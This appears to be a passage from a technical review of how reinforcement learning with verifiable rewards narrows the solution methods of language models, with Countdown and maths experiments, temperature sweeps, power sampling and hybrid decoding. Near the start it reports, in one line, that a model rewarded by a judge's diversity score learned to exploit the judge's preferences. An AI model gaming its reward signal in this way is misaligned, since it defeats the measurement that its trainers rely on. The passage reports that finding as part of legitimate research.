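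With that judge, they found that GRPO cut the average number of different approaches in 16 of Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 2.30 to 1.79, even though it raised pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4%. They also tested three methods that reward variety in wording, equations or embeddings during RLVR. On the 7-billion-parameter model, all three left fewer approaches than ordinary GRPO (1.51 to 1.57, compared with 1.76). Rewarding the judge's diversity score did not help either, because the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences.

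Another option for mathematics is to group answers by their first complete calculation, which needs no judge. However, this groups together answers that start with the same calculation and then use different methods, and it can separate answers that carry out the same steps in a different order.

### Every solution to a number game

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided clustering by using Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The player may add, subtract, multiply, divide and use brackets. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 both work. A program listed every solution, ignoring differences in the order or grouping of additions and multiplications. A second program, written separately, produced identical lists for 500 problems.

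Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and saved a copy of the model every 25 steps. Each copy made 320 attempts at each of 150 new problems, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 7.6% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 25 | 0.5% | 21.8% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
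| Step 75 | 12.9% | 48.2% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while coverage fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Zhou and Li describe the rise in pass@1 as more than fiftyfold, but it is about 5.6-fold. A fiftyfold rise would fit a comparison with step 25.

The loss is measured against an early checkpoint, not the untrained model. The base model's coverage was 9.7%, lower than at the end of training, because it rarely produced the required format. The final model also had a higher pass@256 than the base model. In this experiment, solutions appeared during the first 50 steps and disappeared later. If the early steps mainly taught the format, the base model could already work out many of these solutions, but the measurements cannot confirm that.

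Slightly more than half of the fall in coverage came from 33 problems that the model solved at step 50 but not at step 275. The rest came from 58 problems that it solved at both steps. On those 58, coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6% even though pass@64 rose slightly, from 96.0% to 97.1%. In 320 attempts at each problem, the model wrote about 37 correct answers at step 50 and about 236 at step 275, but the later answers included only about half as many different valid solutions.

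The 33 lost problems are harder to interpret. At step 275, none of the 320 attempts at any of them contained a readable answer, and 2,048 attempts per problem also failed to solve any of them. The token budget may be one reason, since it was 256, a quarter of what the model had during training. When Zhou and Li made the model continue from a retry point in its failed answers, without supplying any arithmetic, it reached a valid solution 11.7% of the time. The model could therefore still solve some of these problems under other conditions.

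Zhou and Li repeated the measurement on a public series of checkpoints from GRPO training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this time with 1,024 tokens per answer and 135 problems. Between steps 25 and 450, pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9% and coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%. At least 90% of answers were in the right format at both steps, so a change in format cannot explain the fall in coverage.

### Starting a solution and finishing it

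A solution can disappear because the model stops starting it or because the model can no longer finish it. To separate these causes, Zhou and Li grouped Countdown solutions into families that share the same first number and operator. The two solutions to the example above both begin with 4 ×, so they belong to one family. The chance of solving a problem through a particular family is

access × execution

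where access is the chance that the model starts the family, and execution is the chance that it finishes correctly once started. If a model starts a family in 2% of attempts and finishes half of those correctly, it succeeds that way in 1% of attempts. If training cuts access to 0.01%, the family will almost certainly be missing from 320 answers, however good the execution.

To measure execution, Zhou and Li began the model's answer with a line such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let the model continue. They chose up to two families per problem and counted only solutions within the chosen family.

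| Text supplied | Completion at step 50 | Completion at step 275 |
|---|---|---|
| No arithmetic | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| First number and operator | 11.3% | 21.2% |
| Completed first calculation | 10.2% | 27.6% |

At step 275, supplying only the first number and operator raised completion of the chosen family from 1.8% to 21.2%. This is well above chance, since only about 7% of possible continuations from such a start reach the target. Completion was also higher than at step 50, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions even though it chose from a narrower range of openings on its own.

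Part of the jump from 1.8% may have occurred simply because the extra line got the model to calculate at all. With the problem restated in neutral words and no arithmetic supplied, the model found a solution of any kind in only 6.0% of attempts, compared with its usual 28.5%. In the GRPO run, which kept the model's normal prompt, the increase was smaller, from 10.4% to 18.8%.

Stronger evidence comes from 28 families that the model started in at least 5% of attempts at step 50 but in none of 320 at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied the opening, the later model completed these families 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the earlier one. However, the model had once used these families regularly, and in a wider set of 276 families that it never started, it completed only 8.7%. Some missing solutions therefore need little more than a different opening, which is why Zhou and Li also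 tried higher temperatures and other remedies. Many of the rarest can't be recovered so easily.

Most of the fall in token probabilities also occurs in the opening. Zhou and Li took 1,530 valid solutions written by a program and calculated the probability the model gave each token at steps 25 and 275. In the PPO run, the natural logarithm of that probability fell by an average of 4.50 per token before the first operator and 0.28 per token after it. On average, a token in the opening became about 90 times less likely, and a later token about 1.3 times less likely. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71. The contrast is smaller over whole solutions because the opening is much shorter than the rest. Summed over all tokens in the PPO run, the fall was 8.5 before the operator and 3.1 after it.

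Zhou and Li explain the narrowing with a simplified model of training. If q is the access to a family, μ its execution and μ̄ the average success rate over all attempts, the push that training gives to the family's score is

q × (μ − μ̄)

Training gives a rare family only a weak push, even if it works well. Suppose one family succeeds 90% of the time and the only alternative succeeds 50% of the time. If the model starts the better family in half of its attempts, the average success rate is 0.7 and the push is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7), or 0.10. If it starts that family in only 2% of attempts, the push is about 0.008. A good method can stay rare, and chance or updates on other problems may remove it before it becomes common.

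The model's chance of solving a problem rose between steps 50 and 275. Zhou and Li attribute 65.5% of the rise to execution and 34.5% to access.

### A word problem about cookies

Most mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so for these Zhou and Li compared the first calculation in each solution. In one of their examples, from GSM8K, Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as he did last year. He bakes 15 more than he meant to, drops 5 and has 110 left. The task is to find how many he baked last year.

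One method works backwards from the 110 cookies:

110 + 5 = 115, then 115 − 15 = 100, then 100 / 2 = 50

Another calls last year's number x and sets up an equation:

2x + 15 − 5 = 110, so x = 50

Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, answered correctly 59 times in 64 attempts and worked backwards in 10 of those answers. A version trained directly from it with RLVR worked backwards in none of its 64 answers and used the equation in 53. Both models have a pass@64 of 100% on this problem.

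If the trained model still worked backwards as often as the base model, it would have less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of never doing so in 64 answers. The drop is real, although the trained model's true rate of working backwards could still be as high as about 5%. Zhou and Li picked this problem as an illustration, so this result does not show how common such losses are.

They also count 6 backward solutions from OLMo-3 7B after its RLVR stage. One of them shows the weakness of sorting solutions by their first calculation. It starts with 110 + 5 = 115 but then solves 2x + 15 = 115, mixing the two methods.

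Measurements on more problems support the same conclusion. Among correct GSM8K answers, the entropy of the first calculation fell from 0.89 for the base model to 0.29 for the trained one. (Two equally common first calculations would give 0.69.) Because only correct answers were counted, the removal of wrong answers cannot account for the drop. Zhou and Li then supplied first calculations that the base model had used but that had not appeared in 64 answers from the trained model. The trained model went on to a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. It could evidently still work from first calculations it no longer used, although it may sometimes have returned to its usual method after the supplied step.

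### How kinds of training compare

Applying RLVR directly to a base model narrowed the range of first calculations more than the later stages of OLMo-3's training did. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 64 answers per problem.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after direct RLVR | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
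| OLMo-3 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 78.1% | 1.19 |
| OLMo-3 7B after DPO | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
| OLMo-3 7B after RLVR | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 |

The OLMo-3 figures start after supervised fine-tuning, so they exclude any loss at that stage. Karouzos and colleagues measured from the base model onwards and found that the Think version lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning.

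Part of that loss came from the removal of wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, Karouzos and colleagues found that 57–64% of the fall in diversity remained on mathematics, compared with 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. They measured diversity with embeddings after removing the reasoning that Think models write before an answer, so their results give little evidence about whether the models reached those answers by different methods.

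It is less clear whether RLVR narrows a model that has already learned from a teacher. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, Zhou and Li found almost no change in first calculations after reinforcement learning. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) did find a loss when it examined choices throughout a solution. The researchers distilled two base models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, then trained them with RLVR. They sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions to AIME problems, and a language model grouped the continuations that had the same meaning. RLVR reduced the average number of groups by about 2 for Qwen and 8 for Gemma. The RLVR-trained models were nevertheless better at reaching the right answer after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step.

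In mazes, the RLVR version of Qwen3-8B reached the goal in 13.0% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for the version with only supervised fine-tuning. When Saha and colleagues blocked moves into walls, the order reversed: the RLVR version reached the goal in 39.2% of attempts and the supervised-only version in 62.6%. They take this as a sign that RLVR had suppressed valid routes as well as illegal moves. The reversal could also have happened because a model that moves more randomly benefits more when it can no longer hit a wall.

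#### Training on several solutions

Researchers can also use supervised fine-tuning to increase variety. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model the GRPO run started from, on Countdown solutions from their solver. They varied the maximum number of solutions shown for each training problem.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 1 solution per problem | 12.0% | 85.6% | 47.1% |
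| Fine-tuning, up to 2 | 22.1% | 89.3% | 55.1% |
| Fine-tuning, up to 4 | 33.3% | 91.6% | 70.9% |
| Fine-tuning, up to 8 | 29.3% | 90.3% | 76.6% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Fine-tuning on more solutions per problem increased coverage, and even one solution per problem gave more coverage than GRPO. Fine-tuning again had the advantage of correct solutions to copy. GRPO still gave the best single answers.

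Zhou and Li then trained with GRPO for another 500 steps, starting from the model that had seen up to four solutions. Its token entropy averaged only 0.085 over the last 100 steps, which they interpret as a sign that the narrowing had returned. But token entropy does not measure how many solutions remain.

#### An audit of retained modes

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, measured token entropy and solution modes separately. They calculate an effective number of modes,

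N = exp(−Σ q_z ln q_z)

where q_z is the share of correct, validly reasoned answers that use mode z. Five equally common methods give N = 5. If one method accounts for 90% of answers and the other four for 2.5% each, N is only 1.6, although all five methods survive. Retention is N after training divided by N before it, or 32% in this example. A low figure can therefore mean that methods have become rare, not that they have vanished.

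They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six versions of RLVR, each for one pass through 8,000 problems. Depending on the version, the smaller model kept 83.7% to 99.9% of its effective number of modes, and the larger kept 85.9% to 96.2%. GTPO kept the least at both sizes, but that was still about 85%, even though it drove token entropy almost to zero. The near-zero entropy in Zhou and Li's extra GRPO run therefore may not mean that most solutions had disappeared.

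These losses are much smaller than the two-thirds fall in Countdown. The studies differ in task, training method and measure, and any of these could explain the gap. On MATH500, the versions of RLVR that retained more modes tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six versions of the smaller model and 1.00 across five of the larger. Yu and colleagues call this link exploratory. With so few versions and only one training run for each, the link could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Another limitation is that a language model judged whether the reasoning was valid.

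#### Preference tuning

Preference tuning could remove methods more directly than RLVR. A verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, whatever its method, but a judge of whole answers can favor one correct method over another. The evidence for this is mixed. In OLMo-3, DPO reduced diversity by only 4% of the base model's level in the Think version, but by much more in the Instruct version. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO slightly increased diversity on a few mathematics and coding tasks, and in Zhou and Li's comparison it raised the entropy of the first calculation from 1.19 to 1.27.

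Shypula and colleagues counted modes by running programs, without using a judge. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, sampled 32 programs for each, and treated two programs as the same if they produced identical outputs on every test input. Among programs that ran without errors, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. The preference-tuned models still had more usable variety overall because more of their programs worked.

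This count groups programs by their outputs, so two different algorithms with the same outputs count as one mode. The preference-tuned group included Tülu 3 models that had also been trained with RLVR, so the extra duplicates may not all come from preference tuning.

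## Testing whether a higher temperature brings lost solutions back

A trained model may almost never start a solution that it could still finish. More random sampling might lead it to start that solution more often, so researchers have tried raising the temperature. This brought back some lost solutions but never all of them, and at the highest temperatures the model's single answers were correct far less often. Most of the tests also stayed at or below T = 1, where sampling is no more random than the model's learned probabilities.

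### What temperature can change

Sampling at temperature T divides the learned log-odds between any two tokens (the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities) by T, so the more likely token stays more likely. The temperature applies at every step of an answer, so raising it makes token choices more random at steps that were already reliable, as well as at the opening.

Suppose the opening of a lost solution has log-odds of −8 against the only alternative. This is close to what Zhou and Li measured in their PPO run, where the log-probability of the openings of Countdown solutions fell by a total of 8.5. Also suppose that at each later step, the model chooses the right token 99% of the time and a single wrong one 1% of the time. Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 halves all the log-odds. The opening's log-odds rise to −4, while those of each later step fall from 4.6 to 2.3, which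 lowers the chance of choosing the right token at that step from 99% to 91%.

| Part of the solution | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 | Effect of the higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening alone | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 56 | 54 times likelier |
| Opening and 10 later steps | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 145 | 23 times likelier |
| Opening and 100 later steps | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 800,000 | about 100 times rarer |

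Each later step reduces the remaining gain by about 8%, so the higher temperature stops helping at about 46 steps. For a longer solution, a smaller temperature increase works better but helps little. With 100 later steps, the best temperature is about 1.1, which makes the whole solution only 25% more likely. With 10 later steps, the best temperature is about 2.8, which makes it 30 times more likely.

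Real answers can tolerate more randomness, because many tokens are harmless choices of wording and a model can sometimes correct its own errors. But there are also more ways to go wrong, because each step has tens of thousands of possible wrong tokens, which all gain probability as the temperature rises.

Truncation can also prevent the opening from being sampled. In the example, with top-p set to 0.95 and applied after the temperature, the opening cannot be sampled until T exceeds 2.7, because the alternative holds at least 95% of the probability until then. The errors at later steps can be sampled from about T = 1.6, so between those two temperatures the extra randomness allows errors without recovering any lost solutions.

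### Raising the trained model's temperature

Yue and colleagues tested whether low entropy explains the trained model's narrower range. They kept the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, at T = 0.6 and raised the temperature of its RLVR version until the two models' outputs had about the same entropy. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, this took T = 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Its pass@k improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's. Yue and colleagues conclude that reduced entropy accounts for only part of the narrowing.

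However, matching the average entropy doesn't restore the same choices. Suppose a base model picks evenly among five openings and then writes 99 tokens with no uncertainty. Its entropy averages 0.016 per token. A trained model that always uses the same opening could have the same average by being slightly unsure of every later token, and the other four openings would still be missing.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* compares three temperatures for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO directly from the base model, using all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and a top-p of 0.95. Pass@256 was 58.3% at T = 0.4, 61.4% at T = 0.6 and 59.1% at T = 0.8. The base model reached 61.6% at T = 0.6, so the trained model's advantage was gone by 256 attempts, and neither raising nor lowering the temperature restored it. The results at 0.6 and 0.8 differ by only about three problems, too few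 to establish that 0.6 is the best setting.

None of these temperatures is above 1. Going from 0.6 to 0.9 removes some of the sharpening that a low temperature adds, but it cannot raise an unlikely opening's log-odds above where training left them. So neither the entropy match on AMC23 nor the three-temperature comparison tests whether flattening the learned probabilities would bring solutions back.

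#### A sweep up to T = 2

Zhou and Li did test temperatures above 1. They sampled the final Countdown model, from step 275 of the PPO run, at five temperatures with different combinations of top-p and min-p. They sampled 320 attempts at each of the 150 problems for each setting. The table shows the results without top-p.

| Temperature | Pass@1, no truncation | Solution coverage, no truncation | Pass@1, min-p 0.05 | Solution coverage, min-p 0.05 |
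|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27.7% | 13.8% | 28.3% | 10.9% |
| 1.0 | 26.7% | 14.9% | 27.5% | 13.1% |
| 1.3 | 22.2% | 16.9% | 26.7% | 14.9% |
| 1.6 | 10.7% | 18.4% | 25.6% | 16.5% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 14.7% | 23.8% | 19.4% |

At the usual settings of T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9, the model had a pass@1 of 28.4% and covered 10.8% of the valid solutions. Turning off top-p raised coverage to 13.8%, slightly more than raising the temperature to 1.0 with top-p still on. Coverage was highest at T = 2.0 with min-p, reaching 19.4%, but pass@1 fell to 23.8%. The model at step 50 had covered 33.7% of the valid solutions, so the best setting recovered a little over a third of the lost coverage.

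The same setting recovered more of the lost pass@64, raising it from 37.7% to 46.7%, compared with 50.0% at step 50. At 46.7%, the model solved at least 70 of the 150 problems, up from 58 at the usual settings. Some of the additional problems may be among the 33 it had lost. Its earlier attempts at those 33 contained no readable answers, so part of the improvement could come from finishing more answers.

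Raising the temperature was much better at finding rare openings than making extra attempts was. When Zhou and Li drew 1,024 answers per problem without changing the temperature, the first 512 missed 337 families of solutions, and the next 512 included only one of them.

Training made some openings far less likely, which helps explain why even T = 2 recovered so little. In valid solutions written by the solver, the token whose probability fell most went from an average log-probability of −8.6 at step 25 to −16.1 at step 275, or from about 1 in 5,400 to 1 in 10 million. If one other token held nearly all the remaining probability, T = 2 would raise the chance to about 1 in 3,100. All 320 attempts would still miss the token about 90% of the time.

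Coverage with min-p was still rising at T = 2.0, so the sweep may not have reached the maximum coverage. The comparison also favours the later model in one respect, because only its temperature was tuned. Step 50's coverage of 33.7% was measured at the usual settings and might also rise at a higher temperature.

An earlier checkpoint was a better choice than most of these settings. At step 125, with the usual T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9, the model had a pass@1 of 27.6% and a coverage of 20.5%. That is almost the same accuracy as at step 275 and slightly more coverage than the final model reached at any temperature. The final model at T = 2.0 with min-p was only slightly better on pass@64, with 46.7% against the earlier checkpoint's 44.6%.

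Countdown should also be an easy case for a high temperature. Zhou and Li estimate that only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation remain after the opening, which is similar to the 10-step solution in the worked example. The trained model's answers to the AIME problems averaged 6,504 tokens, so there are far more points at which a high temperature could spoil them.

### Sharpening the base model

If RLVR did no more than sharpen the base model's probabilities, sharpening them without any training should give similar results. A higher temperature might then undo much of what RLVR had done. The obvious way to sharpen a model is to lower its temperature, but this treats each token separately. Power sampling, which Karan and Du proposed in 2025, sharpens the probabilities of whole answers instead. It aims to sample each answer y with probability

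p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

where p(y) is the base model's probability for the complete answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

A temperature of 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but it rescales them at each token, before the model has produced the rest of the answer. As a result, the two methods can favor different openings. Suppose opening A has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely answers, while opening B has probability 0.4 and leads to one. Each answer through A then has probability 0.06, and the answer through B has probability 0.4. At T = 1/4, the model chooses A 84% of the time. Under power sampling with α = 4, it chooses B 99.5% of the time, because the fourth power shrinks A's ten small probabilities far more than B's single large one.

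There are too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities, so power sampling uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method repeatedly proposes a change to a draft and accepts or rejects it according to the target probabilities. Given enough steps, each draft appears in proportion to its target probability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* divided each answer into 16 blocks and used 10 steps per block, following Karan and Du's settings. The next table gives pass@1 for the base models under three kinds of sampling and for their RLVR versions.

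| Benchmark and model | T = 0.6 | Greedy | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
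| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling produced 18% to 27% of the improvement that RLVR did. It also slightly narrowed the range of problems solved. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 problems under power sampling and 408 under ordinary sampling. Ten problems were solved only by ordinary sampling and two only by power sampling.

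On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Sharpening may favour repetitive text, since each repetition is easy to predict from the one before. The sampler may also have needed more steps to approach its target distribution on long answers. Karan and Du reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500, so the outcome evidently depends on the models or settings.

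Answer lengths also suggest that the trained model is more than a sharpened base model. On AIME, the RLVR version of Qwen3-4B averaged 6,504 tokens per answer, twice the base model's 3,248. Each extra token lowers the probability of the complete answer, so sharpening whole answers tends to favour shorter ones, unless the added text is almost certain.

#### Where the two models disagree

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports a more direct test that combines the two models in one answer. At each step, both models compute their most likely next token. If they agree, the base model samples the next token as usual at T = 0.6. If they disagree, the answer takes the trained model's most likely token. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, yet the hybrid raised the base model's pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model.

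Changing the temperature cannot reproduce these replacements, because the trained model ranks a different token first than the base model does at each disagreement, and temperature doesn't change how tokens are ranked. For the same reason, raising the trained model's temperature can make the base model's top-ranked token more likely at these positions but cannot make it the most likely token again.

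Two control experiments separate the effect of the new choices from that of choosing more decisively. Every hybrid answer began with "Alright", so in the first experiment the researchers made the base model begin with that word and then continue by itself. This raised its pass@1 to 13.2%. In the second, they also used the base model's own most likely token at each later disagreement, which is equivalent to setting T = 0 at those positions, and pass@1 rose only to 14.7%. The remaining 3.7 points required the trained model's choices.

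Lowering the temperature only at the start of the answer did not help either. When the base model wrote its first 100 tokens greedily or at a low temperature, pass@1 stayed close to its usual level and pass@16 fell.

Many of the replacements probably made no difference to the mathematics. In 38 successful answers to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary rewording. Others changed the course of the solution. In one AIME problem, the base model could count two families of integer pairs but never checked whether they overlapped. In one hybrid answer to that problem, the trained model's "Wait" replaced the start of a new section heading, and the base model then found the pair it had counted twice.

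### Other ways to recover solutions

The hybrid also did well with many attempts. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the same AIME problems.

| Sampling method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the hybrid led the trained model by 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model was almost as large, but the interval for that lead ran from −0.3 to 10.7, so the difference could be due to chance. The hybrid's answers were more varied than the trained model's. Its 16 answers to a problem had an average of 9.7 different openings (the first 300 characters), compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 15.6 for the base model.

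Choosing one model to write each whole answer did not have the same effect. When the trained model made 92% of the attempts and the base model made the rest, pass@1 was about the same as the hybrid's, but pass@256 was 61.5%, no better than with the trained model alone. The base model made only about 20 of the 256 attempts, too few to find most of its rare solutions.

The hybrid's advantage is much less certain if each method gets the same amount of computation. The hybrid runs both models at every step, so one of its attempts uses about as much computation as two from the trained model, or nearly as much as four from the base model, whose answers are about half as long. Doubling the attempts from 128 to 256 added 4.3 points for the trained model and 9.1 for the base model. If another doubling added even two thirds as much for the base model, the base model would match the hybrid while still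 using less computation.

#### Remedies for the Countdown model

Zhou and Li compared several remedies for the final Countdown model on 100 problems, with 64 attempts per problem. They had chosen the settings on 50 other problems. Because this comparison used fewer attempts and a different set of problems, its coverage figures are not directly comparable with those from the temperature sweep.

| Method | Pass@1 | Solution coverage |
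|---|---|---|
| Final model at T = 0.7 | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Asking for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Forcing a different first operator | 28.6% | 10.4% |
| Raising the temperature to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Mixing in step-50 token scores during reasoning | 27.7% | 12.4% |
| Blending some weights with step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Splitting attempts between steps 50 and 275 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

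Blending weights worked best for a single model. For layers 20 to 28, Zhou and Li replaced each weight with the average of its values at steps 50 and 275. Coverage rose by 4.1 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 6.9. Pass@1 also rose, though this could be due to chance. The blended model takes no more compute to run than the original, but the method requires a saved copy of the earlier weights.

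Splitting the attempts between two checkpoints raised coverage the most, by 10 points, but also reduced accuracy the most. The drop in accuracy was unavoidable because half the attempts came from a model that was right only about 5% of the time. It would matter less to a user with a perfect checker, who might do even better by making all 64 attempts with the step-50 model. That model had much higher coverage than the other checkpoint, but the comparison does not include using it alone.

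Raising the temperature increased coverage by 1.6 points and mixing token scores increased it by 1.3, so the coverage results do not support as sharp a distinction as Zhou and Li make when they class the first method as a failure and the second as a success. The methods differ mainly in pass@1, which fell by 1.4 points at the higher temperature and hardly changed with score mixing. The comparison also stopped at T = 1.0, although coverage in the sweep was highest at T = 2.0 with min-p.

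They also tried giving each opening its own share of the attempts. For each problem, they took up to three failed answers, added every opening that could lead to a solution, and sampled 16 continuations of each. With the same number of generated tokens, the step-275 model covered 7.7 points more of the valid solutions than with ordinary sampling and solved 19 more of the 128 problems in the comparison. The method did not improve results at step 50, when the model still used a wider range of openings.

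This method depends on a solver that knows which openings work, and anyone with such a solver already has the solutions. A wrong opening can also make the model less likely to reach a valid solution. On the problems the model had lost, 22.7% of continuations reached a valid solution after a workable opening, compared with 11.7% when no arithmetic was supplied and 6.9% after an opening that could not work.

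Raising the temperature only for the opening would not require a solver. In the worked example, using T = 2 for the opening and T = 1 afterwards would make the solution 54 times more likely, regardless of how many steps follow. The table includes no test of this. The approach would require a way to recognise where the opening ends, which is harder in ordinary mathematics than in Countdown.

### Surveys and ordinary text

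Temperature also did little to restore variety in two studies outside reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared text from three families of base models with the text used to train them. Given the same beginnings, the models wrote less varied continuations than the originals, even when sampling without truncation. Wu and Farnia also tested temperature scaling and concluded that matching the training text's entropy was not enough to restore its variety. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) asked models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from 12 countries would. After DPO on survey answers, the standard deviations of two models' responses were 50% and 62% of those among real respondents. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 increased these figures only to 51% and 65%. Ziaei did not test temperatures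 above 1, which would flatten the learned probabilities, so this study also leaves open whether doing so would help. In a separate test on most of the same data, Ziaei took about 5% of the first model's answers from a smaller model without the survey training. This raised the spread from 51% to 62% and lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 57.0%.
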